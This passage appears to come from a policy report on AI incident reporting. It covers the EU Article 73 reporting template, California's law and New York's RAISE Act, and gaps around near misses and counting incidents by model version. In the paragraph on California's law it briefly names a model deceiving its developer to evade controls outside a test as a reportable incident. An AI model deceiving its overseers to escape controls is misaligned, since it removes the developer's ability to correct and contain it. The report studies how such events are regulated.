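Individual incident reports may at least name a version. The European Commission published a draft template for Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Sidhu and colleagues write that the template has fields for the product's serial or batch number and its software and firmware versions. A product's software version may stay the same when the model behind it changes, so the template would be more useful if it also had a field for the version of the weights.

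California's law covers much rarer events. Critical safety incidents include the theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and of these incidents only this kind can be reportable before anyone is harmed.

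New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version set much higher thresholds for incidents: 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Both state laws apply to only a few developers, and neither requires analysis by version. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the laws also don't require public disclosure of the reports.

Mengesha and colleagues also complain that reports under Articles 55 and 73 reach different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. But both kinds of report should eventually reach the Commission, because national authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident and the AI Office is part of it. The Commission still has no duty to count the reports by model version, and without exposure data it couldn't calculate an incident rate.

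### Gaps that the rules leave open

Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that organisations often have no plan for what to do when monitoring finds something unusual. They wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. A developer can fill this gap by writing down, before each release, who may halt it and how likely a defect must be before they do. People are less likely to adjust the threshold to suit the company if they set it before they know which version has a problem.

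Other gaps need cooperation. Rao and colleagues cite work that found no central body to receive reports of AI flaws, and one participant didn't know where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a traditional security vulnerability. Participants also saw little incentive for companies to report incidents. A law that covers only the most serious events gives companies little added incentive to report common failures.

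Sidhu and colleagues found that official definitions differ on whether an event counts if it could have caused harm but didn't. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting these near misses in AI, although older high-risk industries rely on such systems. A nurse who catches a wrong dose before anyone gives it has found the same defect as one who notices it afterwards. Requiring reports of every near miss would reveal more defects but create more work for companies and for the authorities that have to read the reports.

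Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count harm from one model when the harm is spread over many people or separate products. If 20 companies each receive three reports of wrong doses from the same version, an authority could record one incident, 20 or 60. The authority doesn't need to choose between these counts to find a defect, provided it records the number of cases, the version and the exposure for each company.
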